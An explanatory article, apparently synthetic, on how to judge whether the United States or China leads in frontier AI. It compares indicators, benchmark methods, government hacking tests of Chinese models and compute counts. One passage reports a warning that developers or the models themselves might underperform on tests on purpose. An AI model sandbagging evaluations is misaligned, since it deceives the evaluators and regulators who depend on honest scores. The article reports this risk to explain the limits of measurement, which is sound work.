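# How to Judge Whether a Country Leads in Frontier AI

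## What does it mean for a country to lead in frontier AI?

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability reached by a given date. Companies in the United States and China make nearly all of them, and governments, companies and journalists often claim that one of the two countries is ahead. They base this claim on very different measurements, such as test scores, chips, the time a new model takes to train, and the number of people who use AI at work. Nobody can measure national AI capability directly, so each of these serves as an indicator, a quantity used in its place.

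Different indicators favor different countries. JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026), a briefing for clients, credits the United States with a clear advantage in hardware and a narrower one in models, and China with a growing edge in energy. People disagree about who leads partly because they disagree about facts like these, and partly because they use "lead" to mean at least four different things. Telling these meanings apart requires a rough idea of how companies make and run the models.

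### How developers make and run a frontier model

Before the training run that produces a finished model, developers test ideas at small scale, generate artificial training data and train some models that they never release. This exploration takes most of the compute (processing power) that they devote to research and development. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated that final runs accounted for 9.6 per cent of such spending at OpenAI in 2024, 12.3 per cent at Z.ai and 22.6 per cent at MiniMax. Z.ai and MiniMax are Chinese companies that disclosed their accounts when they listed in Hong Kong. The margins of error are wide because Denain and Wu had to assume rental prices and how fully the chips were used. Without the Hailuo family of models, MiniMax's share drops to about 12 per cent.

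The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes AI development as a series of stages that overlap in practice. Developers first collect and filter data. In pre-training, they feed the model billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound, and an algorithm adjusts the strengths of the model's internal connections, called weights, when it makes mistakes. According to the report, this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is a base model with broad knowledge, which developers refine in post-training. They train it further on chosen examples and use reinforcement learning, rewarding the outputs they want and penalising the others. In mathematics and programming, the reward can come from an automatic check of the answer. Developers alternate post-training with tests until they are satisfied with the results. They then connect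 the model to tools such as web search and release it, either as an open-weight model that anyone can download or as a service on machines they control. They keep some models inside the company.

Running a trained model, called inference, uses compute for every task, and reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, use much more. Since January 2025, improvements have come increasingly from post-training and from extra compute during inference. Comparing two countries by their largest pre-training runs therefore misses a growing part of what makes a model good.

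Developers can also take a shortcut called distillation, training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. This is cheap and works even when the stronger model's owner keeps its weights secret. But it requires a stronger model that already exists, so it cannot directly advance the frontier.

### Four things that people call leading

In most headlines, leading in frontier AI means having the best model now, and test results usually support that claim. Epoch AI, a research group that keeps public databases on models and chips, found in data through December 2025 that every frontier model since 2023 had come from the United States.

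A laboratory that has caught up by distillation may have an excellent model but lack the means to surpass the model it distilled. A laboratory's budget for experiments is better evidence of whether it can build the next model than its latest benchmark score. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024. Denain and Wu estimate that MiniMax spent $141 million and Z.ai $216 million in twelve-month periods ending in 2025.

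A country may also lead in its capacity to run models at scale. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* discusses labs that come close to the frontier on some tests with far less compute than their rivals. These labs still find it harder to serve many users. A country short of chips could publish a first-rate open-weight model but be unable to run millions of copies of it.

A country can also be judged by the benefit it gets from using AI, in productivity, science or military strength, even if someone else built the model. Analysts at JPMorganChase think the US and Chinese governments have made different bets. Washington has bet mostly on frontier capability, and Beijing on fast adoption across the economy and exports of cheaper models that are good enough. Each could therefore claim to lead by its own definition. The analysts also say the productivity gains that motivate American investment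 had not yet appeared in the economy as a whole as of May 2026.

The usual indicators fall into four groups, and each group bears on some senses of leading more than on others.

| Group | Examples | Sense of leading it mainly bears on |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Chips, electricity, data, money, skilled staff | Building the next model; running models at scale |
| Process | Length of the training cycle, interval between releases, capability gained per unit of compute | Building the next model |
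| Results | Test scores, months between one country's reaching a level and another's matching it | Having the best model now |
| Use | Share of people and firms using AI, volume of inference, effects on output | Running models at scale; benefit from use |

In much of the public argument over which country leads, one side cites an input, such as chip count, and the other cites a result, such as a test score. A country's chip count helps indicate what its developers might do over the next year or two, while a model's test score shows what they had achieved by its release.

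### Ratios, points and months

People express the gap between countries as a ratio, a difference in score or a length of time. Ratios suit compute and money. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. Differences in score come from benchmarks, or standard tests, and the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many of these into one number per model. The length of time, called the capability lag, is usually given in months and is the easiest of the three to repeat in a speech. Epoch put the average Chinese lag since 2023 at seven months, with a low of four and a high of 14.

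There is no fixed conversion between the three. Converting a ratio into time requires assuming a growth rate. If a quantity multiplies by *g* every year, a country that trails by a factor of *r* is log *r* / log *g* years behind. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* puts annual growth in compute spending at fourfold for Anthropic and threefold for OpenAI. A tenfold gap then equals about 20 months at Anthropic's pace and 25 at OpenAI's, if the trailing country grows at the same rate. The calculation doesn't show how much capability the extra compute adds.

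Points are awkward in another way. The ECI has no natural zero. Epoch sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so a score of 150 does not mean 15 per cent more capability than 130. Converting points back to months requires an assumption about pace, and Epoch's own figures show that the result depends heavily on that assumption. In 2026 Epoch AI reported that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of eight points, or four months. Elsewhere it measured the frontier's rise since September 2024 at 14 points a year, and at that speed eight points take about seven months. Epoch also likened the gap to the distance between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart. The answers probably differ because the frontier moves in jumps, so the time since a closed model first passed a given score need not match the average trend.

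Confusing stocks with flows causes a similar problem. A stock is an amount at a given date, such as the chips installed in a country. A flow is an amount over a period, such as the chips a country adds in a year, or the nearly $10 billion that Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. Suppose one country has 100 units of compute and adds 20 a year, while another has 20 units and adds 40 a year. The first has five times as much compute, but the second is adding it twice as fast and would catch up after four years, so either government could cite a true figure that favours its own country.

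Compute is measured both as a total and as a rate. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation. Developers give the size of a training run as a total number of FLOP and the speed of a chip in FLOP per second. A machine that performs a quadrillion operations per second completes 86,400 quadrillion in a day.

### Whose model, and whose chip?

Comparing countries first requires deciding which country a model or a chip belongs to. Google DeepMind, which makes the Gemini models, has its headquarters in London but an American parent. According to Wikipedia's article *Google DeepMind*, it began in Britain in 2010, and Google bought it in 2014 and merged it with its Google Brain division in 2023. It also has research centres in the United States, Canada, France, Germany and Switzerland.

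Epoch AI's databases assign the Gemini models to countries in more than one way. The table behind the seven-month figure lists them under both the United States and the United Kingdom, although the accompanying text credits every frontier model to the United States. The 2026 table on open-weight models lists the same Gemini models under the United States alone. Epoch AI has a stated rule for its count of large models, those trained with more than 10^23 FLOP. A developer with staff in several countries is counted where it has its headquarters, and joint work by developers from different countries is listed under "Multinational". That count includes 42 models from the United Kingdom and 45 from the whole European Union.

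Which country leads can depend on whether a model is credited to the country where its developer is headquartered or to the country of the developer's owner. In Epoch's table from the end of 2025, Gemini 3 Pro scores 153.99 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scores 152.03. The error ranges overlap, but taken at face value, these scores would put Britain first under a strict headquarters rule, because Google DeepMind is based in London. Hardly anyone called Britain the leader, presumably because they went by DeepMind's American owner.

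Chips raise the same difficulty, with more parties involved. *AI Compute Sovereignty*, by researchers at Oxford and Aalto universities, distinguishes between the country where a data centre is located, the nationality of the company that owns it and the nationality of the company that made its chips. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026) covers 775 existing and planned data-centre projects outside the United States. It finds that American companies operate 18 per cent of the projects but 48 per cent by investment value, a rough proxy for compute. The study could not identify an operator for another 36 per cent of the value, and its data stop in 2024. Even so, a count by location would credit other countries with a large amount of computing run by American companies. The law does not settle the matter, because a state can claim authority both over what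 happens on its territory and over its own companies abroad, and such a claim does not guarantee control.

The companies that own AI compute are also not always the ones that use it. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* reports that SpaceX rents data-centre capacity to Anthropic and Google. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* (2026) estimates that Google and Meta own around a third of the world's AI compute, but that their frontier laboratories use perhaps half of that, which Epoch calls a first-pass guess, because cloud customers and recommendation systems use the rest. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* counts compute by the developer that uses it.

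The right way to count a country's compute depends on the question. Installed compute is counted by location, so it is the right measure for judging which government could cut off a data centre's electricity. Who can train the next model depends on compute access, which includes what a country's developers rent abroad.

### A definition borrowed from air power

In *AI Sovereignty*, Clancy and Naugle (2026) try to define national power in AI. Clancy works at a University of Maryland laboratory for intelligence and security, and Naugle at Sandia National Laboratories, part of the US nuclear weapons complex. They look at AI as a military planner might, comparing training a model to designing and prototyping a combat aircraft, and inference to flying the fleet. Analysts sort jets into generations, and a small fleet of fifth-generation jets would do well against a larger fleet of second-generation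 ones. A country that buys its jets abroad, or flies them from a borrowed carrier, depends on a partner who can withdraw.

They propose four measures of national power. The first is the computing speed, in zettaFLOPS (10^21 operations a second), available to run agentic AI, meaning systems that pursue complex goals on their own. The other three count a country's frontier models in the current generation, in the last three generations and in all generations. These counts are meant to show whether the country keeps pace and how broad and long its experience is. Foreign models that a country has acquired count towards its power.

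Clancy and Naugle measure sovereignty, the extent to which a nation controls its AI independently, with two percentages. The first is the share of the nation's total computing speed that comes from its own sources. The second is the share of the frontier models available to it in each generation that are its own. A country with ten zettaFLOPS, four of them from its own sources, and one domestic model among five frontier models would score 40 and 20 per cent. A country with many foreign-run data centres and foreign models could rank high in power but close to zero in sovereignty, and a single list of leaders would hide that difference.

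The paper calls the measures "notional and qualitative only" and does not calculate them for any country, which would require filling several gaps. It sets the number of models in a generation at five, a choice it acknowledges is arbitrary, and leaves out gains in training efficiency. Counting models also gives a barely competitive model the same weight as the best one in its generation. Compilers of national rankings specify how to combine their measures, but the paper does not do this for its four. The distinction between power and sovereignty still holds despite these gaps, though anyone who wants to calculate the percentages must first decide which chips count as each country's.

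### Four tests of an indicator

The weight an indicator deserves depends on how well it tracks capability, whether outsiders can observe it, how quickly it becomes outdated and how easily an interested party can manipulate it. Few indicators do well on all four criteria.

A measure of leadership should first be judged by how well it tracks frontier AI capability, and compute tracks it imperfectly. More compute helps with every stage of development, but DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, came close to OpenAI on some benchmarks with a fraction of the training compute. Chip counts also include machines that recommend videos or sit idle. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) points out that accelerator counts describe a machine but don't show who can use it, which requires looking at access rules.

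Prabhakar and colleagues note that public sources rarely list all private computing clusters or show how heavily companies use them. Models that companies use only internally are even harder to observe. The JPMorganChase analysts add that neither governments nor companies have much reason to disclose their progress or constraints. In their view, the release of DeepSeek's R1 model in January 2025 revealed a competition that had been largely hidden.

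Some figures, such as model test scores, go out of date within months. For most of 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, put the leading Chinese open-weight models six to ten months behind frontier closed ones. Its later estimate, which NDTV reported, was four to seven months. Electricity supply changes more slowly, so a two-year-old figure for a country's power stations may still be useful.

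Developers can game test scores in either direction. A company looking for customers wants a high score and may tune its model to the test, while a government project that wants to look weak has a reason to score low. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, warn that developers, or the models themselves, might underperform on purpose, and that a developer could lock a model's full abilities behind a password. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours an international halt to frontier development, but the technical point does not depend on that position. Testers have no general method for finding the upper limit of what a model can do, so a low score could mean either that the model is weak or that its developer has held it back.

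## How far apart are the best models when they are tested directly?

In most broad tests during 2026, the best Chinese models performed about as well as American models that were four to eight months older. Some widely quoted rankings show the two countries almost level, while a few tests of hacking ability show a much larger gap. These results differ mostly because testers choose different tasks and use different methods to calculate the gap from the scores.

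### From many benchmarks to one score

A model's result on a benchmark is usually the percentage of tasks it gets right. Each benchmark covers only one kind of work, and it stops distinguishing between models once they all score near the top. The Epoch Capabilities Index avoids both problems by fitting one statistical model to results from dozens of benchmarks. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the pseudonymous blogger scaling01 (2026), explains that Epoch uses Item Response Theory, a method that exam researchers developed to rate students and questions at the same time.

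Each AI model gets a single capability rating, *c*. Each benchmark gets a difficulty, *d*, which is the capability needed to score 50 per cent, and a slope, *s*, which sets how sharply scores rise with capability. The predicted score is 1 / (1 + e^(−*s*(*c* − *d*))). If a benchmark has a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.2, the predicted score is 50 per cent for a model rated 150, 73 per cent for one rated 155 and 98 per cent for one rated 170. The fitting procedure estimates the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that together best reproduce all the recorded scores.

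With this method, a model doesn't have to take every test, and a hard benchmark can still separate two strong models when an easy one no longer can. But the method assumes that a single number describes each model well. A model that is excellent at programming and mediocre at mathematics gets a middling score, which describes neither ability.

Scores also change as new results come in. In Epoch AI's table from the end of 2025, Google DeepMind's Gemini 3 Pro was about two points ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.2. In Epoch's scores to May 2026, GPT-5.2 is ahead by 0.3 points. Neither model had changed, so the new results presumably altered the fit. A difference of a point or two between models is therefore too small to settle which country leads.

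### From a score to a number of months

A backward-looking capability lag is the time since the leading country first reached the trailing country's current level. A forward-looking lag is the time the trailing country will need to reach the leader's current level, so it is a forecast. Published lags are nearly always backward-looking.

Even the backward lag takes some judgement, because models come out at intervals and seldom have identical scores. DeepSeek released its R1 model on 20 January 2025, and Epoch AI scored it at 139.3. In Epoch AI's list of record-setting models, OpenAI's o1-mini, from September 2024, scored 136.6, and its o1, from December 2024, scored 142.7. The lag is four months if an analyst counts from o1-mini, which R1 had passed, and about one month if the analyst counts from o1, which R1 had not caught. A third option is to draw a trend line through each country's best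 models and measure the horizontal distance between the lines. scaling01 prefers this method because it treats both countries alike, but a trend line can hide a sudden change of pace.

Epoch's average lag of seven months is based on data through December 2025, but its newer scores suggest a similar lag. Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026 by the Beijing company Moonshot, scored 151.6. That is higher than GPT-5, from August 2025, and lower than Gemini 3 Pro, from November 2025, so the lag was between five and eight and a half months. GPT-5.5 Pro came out three days after Kimi K2.6 and scored almost eight points higher, a gap of about six and a half months at the recent pace of 14 points a year.

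The error ranges are wide. Kimi K2.6's runs from 148.4 to 159.3, which is more than nine months of progress at that pace. All recent models probably share part of this error, because their ranges all extend upward by a similar amount. If so, the gap between two models is more certain than either model's score.

Epoch's four-month figure for 2026 measures how far open-weight models lag closed ones, so it isn't a direct estimate of the gap between countries. Edwards and Emberson (2026), in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, noted that the lag was up from three months in October 2025. Chinese companies make many of the strongest open-weight models, and journalists often treat this figure as the gap between China and the United States. But some Chinese models are closed, such as the Qwen models that Alibaba offers only as a service, and some American models are open-weight,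 including ones from OpenAI and Google.

The American lead has also been steadier than any single company's. Epoch AI found that GPT-4 held first place on the index for roughly a year after March 2023. The next longest lead, o1's, lasted a little over three months. American companies have kept overtaking one another, so a Chinese developer that caught one of them could still be behind the rest.

### What "2.7 per cent" measures

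In April 2026, many newspapers reported a much smaller gap. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey by a Stanford University institute, concluded that the gap between top American and Chinese models had "closed almost completely". Fortune (2026) gave the most widely repeated figure, a 2.7 per cent lead for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 over Dola-Seed 2.0, made by the Chinese company ByteDance.

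The figure comes from Arena, a website where users put a request to two unnamed models and vote for the answer they prefer. Arena turns the votes into ratings much like chess ratings. The Next Web (2026) gives the two scores for March 2026 as 1,503 and 1,464. The 39-point difference is 2.7 per cent of the lower score.

Only the difference in points between two ratings is meaningful. A model that is *D* points ahead should win a share of votes equal to 1 / (1 + 10^(−*D*/400)). For a 39-point lead, that is about 56 per cent, leaving ties aside, so users would still prefer the Chinese model's answer in about 44 of 100 comparisons. The percentage gap between ratings is not meaningful, because the zero of the scale is arbitrary. If Arena added 1,000 points to every rating, the expected votes would stay the same, but the lead would shrink from 2.7 to 1.6 per cent.

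News reports compare the 2.7 per cent gap with much larger gaps from 2023, which came from a different measure. The older gaps, of 17.5 to 31.6 percentage points, were differences in the share of questions models answered correctly on benchmarks that, according to crypto.news (2026), include MMLU (general knowledge), MATH (mathematics) and HumanEval (programming). The 2.7 per cent is a difference in chess-style ratings, so subtracting it from the older gaps does not show how much the gap has narrowed.

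The gaps did narrow on the older tests, to 0.3, 1.6 and 3.7 percentage points by the end of 2024, according to the same article. But by then the best models from both countries scored close to the maximum, which would have narrowed the gaps even if the American models had kept a large advantage on harder work.

Accounts of who has held first place also conflict. The Next Web, summarising Stanford's index, reported that American and Chinese models had traded the lead several times since DeepSeek's R1 briefly matched the top American model in February 2025. The State of AI Report, an annual review that also tracks Arena, records Chinese models in the top five but none in first place. Arena keeps separate rankings for different kinds of request, which may partly explain the conflict.

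Arena votes are good evidence of which answers people like, but weaker evidence of which model can finish a long or specialised task, because a voter may be unable to check a difficult proof or run a large program.

### Tests by the US and British governments

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, runs the most detailed public tests of Chinese models, but it is also an interested party. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page, which uses the center's new name, lists its tasks, including assessing "adversary" systems and working to ensure "U.S. dominance" of international standards. A finding that Chinese models trail suits that mission, although a finding that they were catching up could equally support a case for more funding or tighter export controls. CAISI publishes enough detail for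 outsiders to judge much of its work.

In July 2026 CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute tested Moonshot's Kimi K3. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers only hacking. One test, ExploitBench, measured how far models got towards a working attack on each of 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent. It never managed to run code of the attacker's choice, the most serious outcome, which the best models achieved on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

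The second test was a simulated company network of about 20 machines, which a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to break into. Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the attack's 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models. It finished the attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best models finished it in six and seven. The testers called the results preliminary and estimated Kimi K3's overall hacking ability from ExploitBench alone.

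Earlier in July CAISI had finished testing GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released on 16 June. CAISI (2026) judged it about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, then six months old. In hacking, GLM-5.2 came close to Claude Opus 4.6, then four months old.

Britain's AI Security Institute independently reached almost the same result for hacking. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 465* that on the institute's 70 narrow tests, GLM-5.2 performed most like Claude Opus 4.6, which had come out 4.3 months earlier. The lag was somewhat longer on simulated networks, where a model has to keep an attack going over many steps. Clark co-founded Anthropic, but the institute made the measurements.

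CAISI's widely quoted figure of eight months comes from an earlier test of DeepSeek V4 Pro, in April 2026. CAISI (2026) used nine benchmarks in five fields and fixed the list before it saw any results. Two were not public, so developers could not easily have trained on them. One was ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles, though a few outside parties may have seen some of its tasks. The other was CAISI's own PortBench, in which a model rewrites a program in another programming language.

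| Benchmark | Field | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking | 71% | 46% | 32% |
| PortBench (private) | Software | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Software | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (semi-private) | Abstract reasoning | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| FrontierScience | Science | 79% | 72% | 74% |
| GPQA-Diamond | Science | 96% | 91% | 90% |
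| OTIS-AIME 2025 | Mathematics | 100% | 92% | 97% |
| PUMaC 2024 | Mathematics | 96% | 95% | 96% |
| SMT 2025 | Mathematics | 99% | 94% | 96% |

CAISI combined the scores using a simpler variant of Epoch's method that gives each task its own difficulty but not its own slope. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 999 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, each plus or minus about 28 points. As with Arena ratings, a 400-point lead multiplies the odds of success by ten. On a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro would solve half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93 per cent of the time. The American model closest to DeepSeek V4 Pro was GPT-5, which was then about eight months old.

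DeepSeek's measured lag depends heavily on three of the nine tests. Its model was 33 to 39 points behind GPT-5.5 on the hacking test, PortBench and ARC-AGI-2, and no more than seven points behind on the other six. CAISI weighted each field equally, and hacking and abstract reasoning had only one test each, so the three tests with large gaps carried half the total weight. An evaluator who gave most of the weight to science and mathematics would have reported a much smaller gap from the same scores.

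A single eight-month lag can't show that Chinese developers were losing ground, since it is close to Epoch's long-run average, but The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* took the evaluation as a claim that they were. CAISI's later result for GLM-5.2 implies a lag of about six months. Two models are too few to establish a trend, but they give no sign that the gap was widening in the first half of 2026.

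The same weaknesses have appeared since CAISI's first comparison, which tested three DeepSeek models against four American ones on 19 benchmarks. Digital Watch's *US AI models outperform Chinese rival DeepSeek* reports that the widest gaps were in software engineering and hacking. CAISI later tested Kimi K2 Thinking, which Moonshot released in November 2025, and found that it trailed older American models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, when it had to work as an agent on these kinds of tasks.

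### The dispute over Kimi K3

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, and many commentators thought it settled the argument. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) contrasted K3's results with earlier estimates that put China six to 12 months behind. The Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* quotes Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, who thought the gap had narrowed to "something approaching a matter of weeks".

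The evidence for this view came from tests available within a day or so. Moonshot published results on 35 benchmarks. By scaling01's count, Kimi K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 12. All three rivals had come out within the previous 50 days. On Arena, Kimi K3 took first place for front-end coding (building the visible part of a website). Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) reports that it tied with GPT-5.6 Sol on general text requests.

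The objection to these results is that Moonshot chose the benchmarks. Of the 35 benchmarks, 24 tested vision or work as an agent. None tested hacking, biology or handling very long documents, and scaling01 found no serious test of mathematics among them. Even on these benchmarks, Kimi K3 lost to Fable 5 more often than it won. It did match the best American models in some useful work, including writing the low-level code that makes AI chips run efficiently, which can speed up a laboratory's own research.

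Independent indices put Kimi K3 further back, by differing amounts. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models, ranked it third on its Intelligence Index, behind Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. scaling01 used the index's past scores to calculate a lag of 1.2 to 1.6 months, or 2.9 months using a trend line. Agent tasks and short programming problems make up 58 per cent of the index, and the model is strong in both.

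Epoch had not yet published an ECI score for Kimi K3, so scaling01 estimated one. The first estimate, converted from the Artificial Analysis result, was 158.3. scaling01 then used Epoch's first test results to calculate the score more directly and got 155.5, with a 90 per cent range from 153.9 to 158.2. Mathematics lowered the score, as Kimi K3 did worse than GPT-5.2 Pro, a seven-month-old model, on a set of very hard problems called FrontierMath. The revised score put Kimi K3 4.4 to 5.3 months behind the American frontier, or 6.1 months by trend line.

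| Test | What it measures | Kimi K3's result |
|---|---|---|
| Moonshot's own list | 35 benchmarks, two-thirds of them vision or agent tasks | Ahead of Fable 5 on 12 |
| Arena | Users' votes | First in front-end coding, tied with GPT-5.6 Sol in text |
| Artificial Analysis index | Mainly agent tasks and programming | Third, 1.2 to 1.6 months behind |
| ECI, as scaling01 estimated it | A broad mix of benchmarks | 4.4 to 5.3 months behind |
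| UK AISI and CAISI | Hacking | 17 of 32 attack steps, against 28.5 |

Like the ECI estimate, the government hacking tests suggest that Moonshot was behind, though they cover only one field and don't measure the lag in months. Together, the results suggest that Moonshot had caught up in several popular kinds of work, especially programming, but was still some months behind on a broader mix. The claim that Kimi K3 "erased" the American lead relies on the tests of those popular kinds of work.

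The choice of index matters even more for forecasts. If scaling01's trend lines for the Artificial Analysis index held, Chinese models would overtake American ones in late 2027. The ECI trend lines never cross, but they imply that a Chinese model will match Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, by about March 2027. That forward lag of 11 months is nearly twice the backward lag on the same data. It depends on an estimated score for Mythos Preview and on both trends continuing.

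### Three per cent in October, nine months in November

In October the state-owned newspaper China Daily reported that the gap between China and the US was about three per cent, the lowest on record. Its article *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) credits Bloomberg Intelligence, the research arm of the financial news company, and gives earlier readings of 15 per cent at the start of the year and nine per cent in May. The Next Web's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* reported six per cent for June.

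*最新报告：美国对华AI领先优势降至3%，历史最低* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 观察者网, traces the number in China Daily to LiveBench, a public ranking that grades models' answers to questions, puzzles and tasks. China Daily does not name the test. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash, released in September, scored 81.1, and Anthropic's best model scored 83.4. The difference is 2.3 points, or 2.8 per cent of the higher score. DeepSeek's model ranked sixth, and three of the top 15 models were Chinese.

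This percentage has a firmer basis than the one from Arena, because a score of zero is meaningful on LiveBench. It still depends on whether one compares points scored, which makes the models look nearly equal, or points lost, which shows a noticeable difference. If 100 is a perfect score, DeepSeek's model lost 18.9 points and Anthropic's lost 16.6, so the Chinese model lost 14 per cent more. Neither comparison gives a lag in months, which would require the date when an American model first scored 81.1.

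Other rankings differed even on which Chinese model was best. China Daily noted that some models from Alibaba, Z.ai and Moonshot scored above DeepSeek's on Artificial Analysis's tests, and SemiAnalysis (2026) reports that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 had reached 60 on the Artificial Analysis index in August. Robert Lea, the Bloomberg Intelligence analyst who gave the three per cent figure, warned that such rankings change.

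Chinese experts also disagree with one another. Zhang Yaqin, who founded an AI institute at Tsinghua University, put the gap at two to three months. Yu Xiaohui, a former head of a government research academy, told an interviewer that Chinese models were broadly comparable with foreign ones in basic abilities but weaker in demanding reasoning and in using tools. Yu has no reason to favour the American side, yet this assessment is close to the pattern in CAISI's results.

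Seven weeks after China Daily's report, Ahmed (2026) warned in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, an article in the technology magazine Tom's Hardware, that Chinese models might end up as much as nine months behind. Ahmed attributed the risk to export controls, immature domestic chips and a crackdown on distillation. This was a forecast about future models, while the three per cent figure described models already on sale, so both could be right. A reader who saw only one of the headlines would get a misleading idea of the race.

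### What distorts the scores

A model scores higher than its ability warrants if its developer trained it on test material, either deliberately or because the questions had spread across the internet. DeepSeek's published results put V4 Pro level with American models about two months old, while CAISI's tests put it level with models about eight months old. Training on leaked questions could account for part of the difference, since V4 Pro did badly on the two tests that CAISI describes as held out. But it did just as badly on the hacking test, which CAISI built from a public collection of exercises. V4 Pro may simply be weaker at long, practical tasks, and DeepSeek may have left such tasks out of its report. Held-out tests reduce the problem of leaks, but outsiders can't inspect the questions or repeat the work.

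Scores also depend on test conditions. A model will usually solve more tasks if it is allowed to work on each one for longer, or if it has better software for planning its steps and running its commands. CAISI says its scores on SWE-Bench Verified, a test of repairing real programs, tend to be lower than other evaluators' scores, probably because it uses different instructions, software and limits. It capped each attempt at that test at 500,000 tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write), weighted by type. The limit for the simulated company network was 100 million. A fixed cap penalises a model that uses many tokens to reach an answer, and scaling01 considers Kimi K3 less efficient in this respect than its American rivals.

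Models given the same limit on text can also differ in cost. CAISI found that DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper to run than GPT-5.4 mini, an American model of similar ability, on five of seven benchmarks. A comparison at equal spending would therefore favour the Chinese model somewhat more. Customers with a budget should compare models at equal spending, but the maximum score is better evidence of what a country's developers can achieve.

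Safety filters can also hide a model's ability. In the Kimi K3 tests, UK AISI and CAISI switched off the American models' protective systems because the models would otherwise have refused many hacking tasks. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting those tasks. Switching off the American systems was the fair way to compare what the developers had built, but the public can't use the American models without them.

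Saturation occurs when the best models score close to the maximum. In CAISI's three mathematics tests, every score for the three models in the table was at least 92 per cent, so the tests could hardly have shown a large gap even if one existed. Stanford's index similarly observed that models were improving faster than the evaluations built to measure them. Saturation nearly always makes the trailing country look closer to the leader than it is. ECI's method reduces this distortion because a test that every strong model passes has little effect on their relative scores, but it still needs a supply of harder tests.

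### Models that the public has not seen

Testers mostly measure released models, but companies can use their models long before releasing them. The best-documented case is Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic's staff got access to a version on 24 February 2026, and the company announced the model on 7 April as part of a restricted programme called Project Glasswing. Customers in general got Claude Fable 5 in June. On scaling01's figures, Fable 5 scores 160 on the ECI and Mythos Preview about 161, so customers got a model of roughly the same level three and a half months after Anthropic's staff. The February version may have been weaker than the one Anthropic announced, which would make the true delay shorter.

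Much less is known about Chinese companies. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Z.ai delayed releasing the weights of GLM-5.3 by two weeks in August because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. But SemiAnalysis notes that customers could use the model through Z.ai's own service in the meantime. Moonshot likewise offered access to Kimi K3 immediately and planned to publish the weights 11 days later. Both delays were between selling access to a model and releasing its weights, so they don't show how long the companies' own staff had been using it.

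The lag between two developers' internal models differs from the public lag only if one developer holds its model back for longer before release. If the American developer held the matching model back for *a* months and the Chinese developer held its own back for *b* months, the internal lag is the public lag plus *a* minus *b*. The upper estimate of the public lag for Kimi K3 is 5.3 months. The internal lag would be 6.7 months if the American company had waited six weeks before release and Moonshot had not waited, but still 5.3 months if both had waited six weeks.

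American companies probably hold their models back for longer, though the evidence is thin. scaling01 guesses that their more thorough safety testing could add a month, and suspects that legal uncertainty over models with dangerous abilities was also delaying releases in mid-2026. The Mythos delay can't be treated as typical of American models, because Anthropic restricted that model for its unusual hacking ability.

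Companies sometimes let outsiders test models before release. Epoch's 2026 table includes results for pre-release versions of GPT-5.5 and lists a mathematics system from Google DeepMind as unreleased. This access requires the company's consent and tends to come shortly before a launch, when the information is about to become public anyway. Meanwhile, the company's staff can already use the model to write code and run experiments for its successor. The date when a developer's staff got its last frontier model therefore matters more than the public release date for judging who will build the next one.

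## How is a country's computing power counted?

A developer's chips limit how fast its staff can use an unreleased model to build the next one. *How to Increase America's AI Lead Over China* (Pilz and Khan, 2026), a report for the Washington think tank Institute for Progress, compares the computing power available to developers in the two countries. It counts in B300 equivalents. One B300 equivalent is the processing speed of one Nvidia B300, a recent chip designed for AI arithmetic. The report projects that at the end of 2026 the top five American developers will average 1.37 million B300 equivalents each, and the top five Chinese developers will average 130,000.

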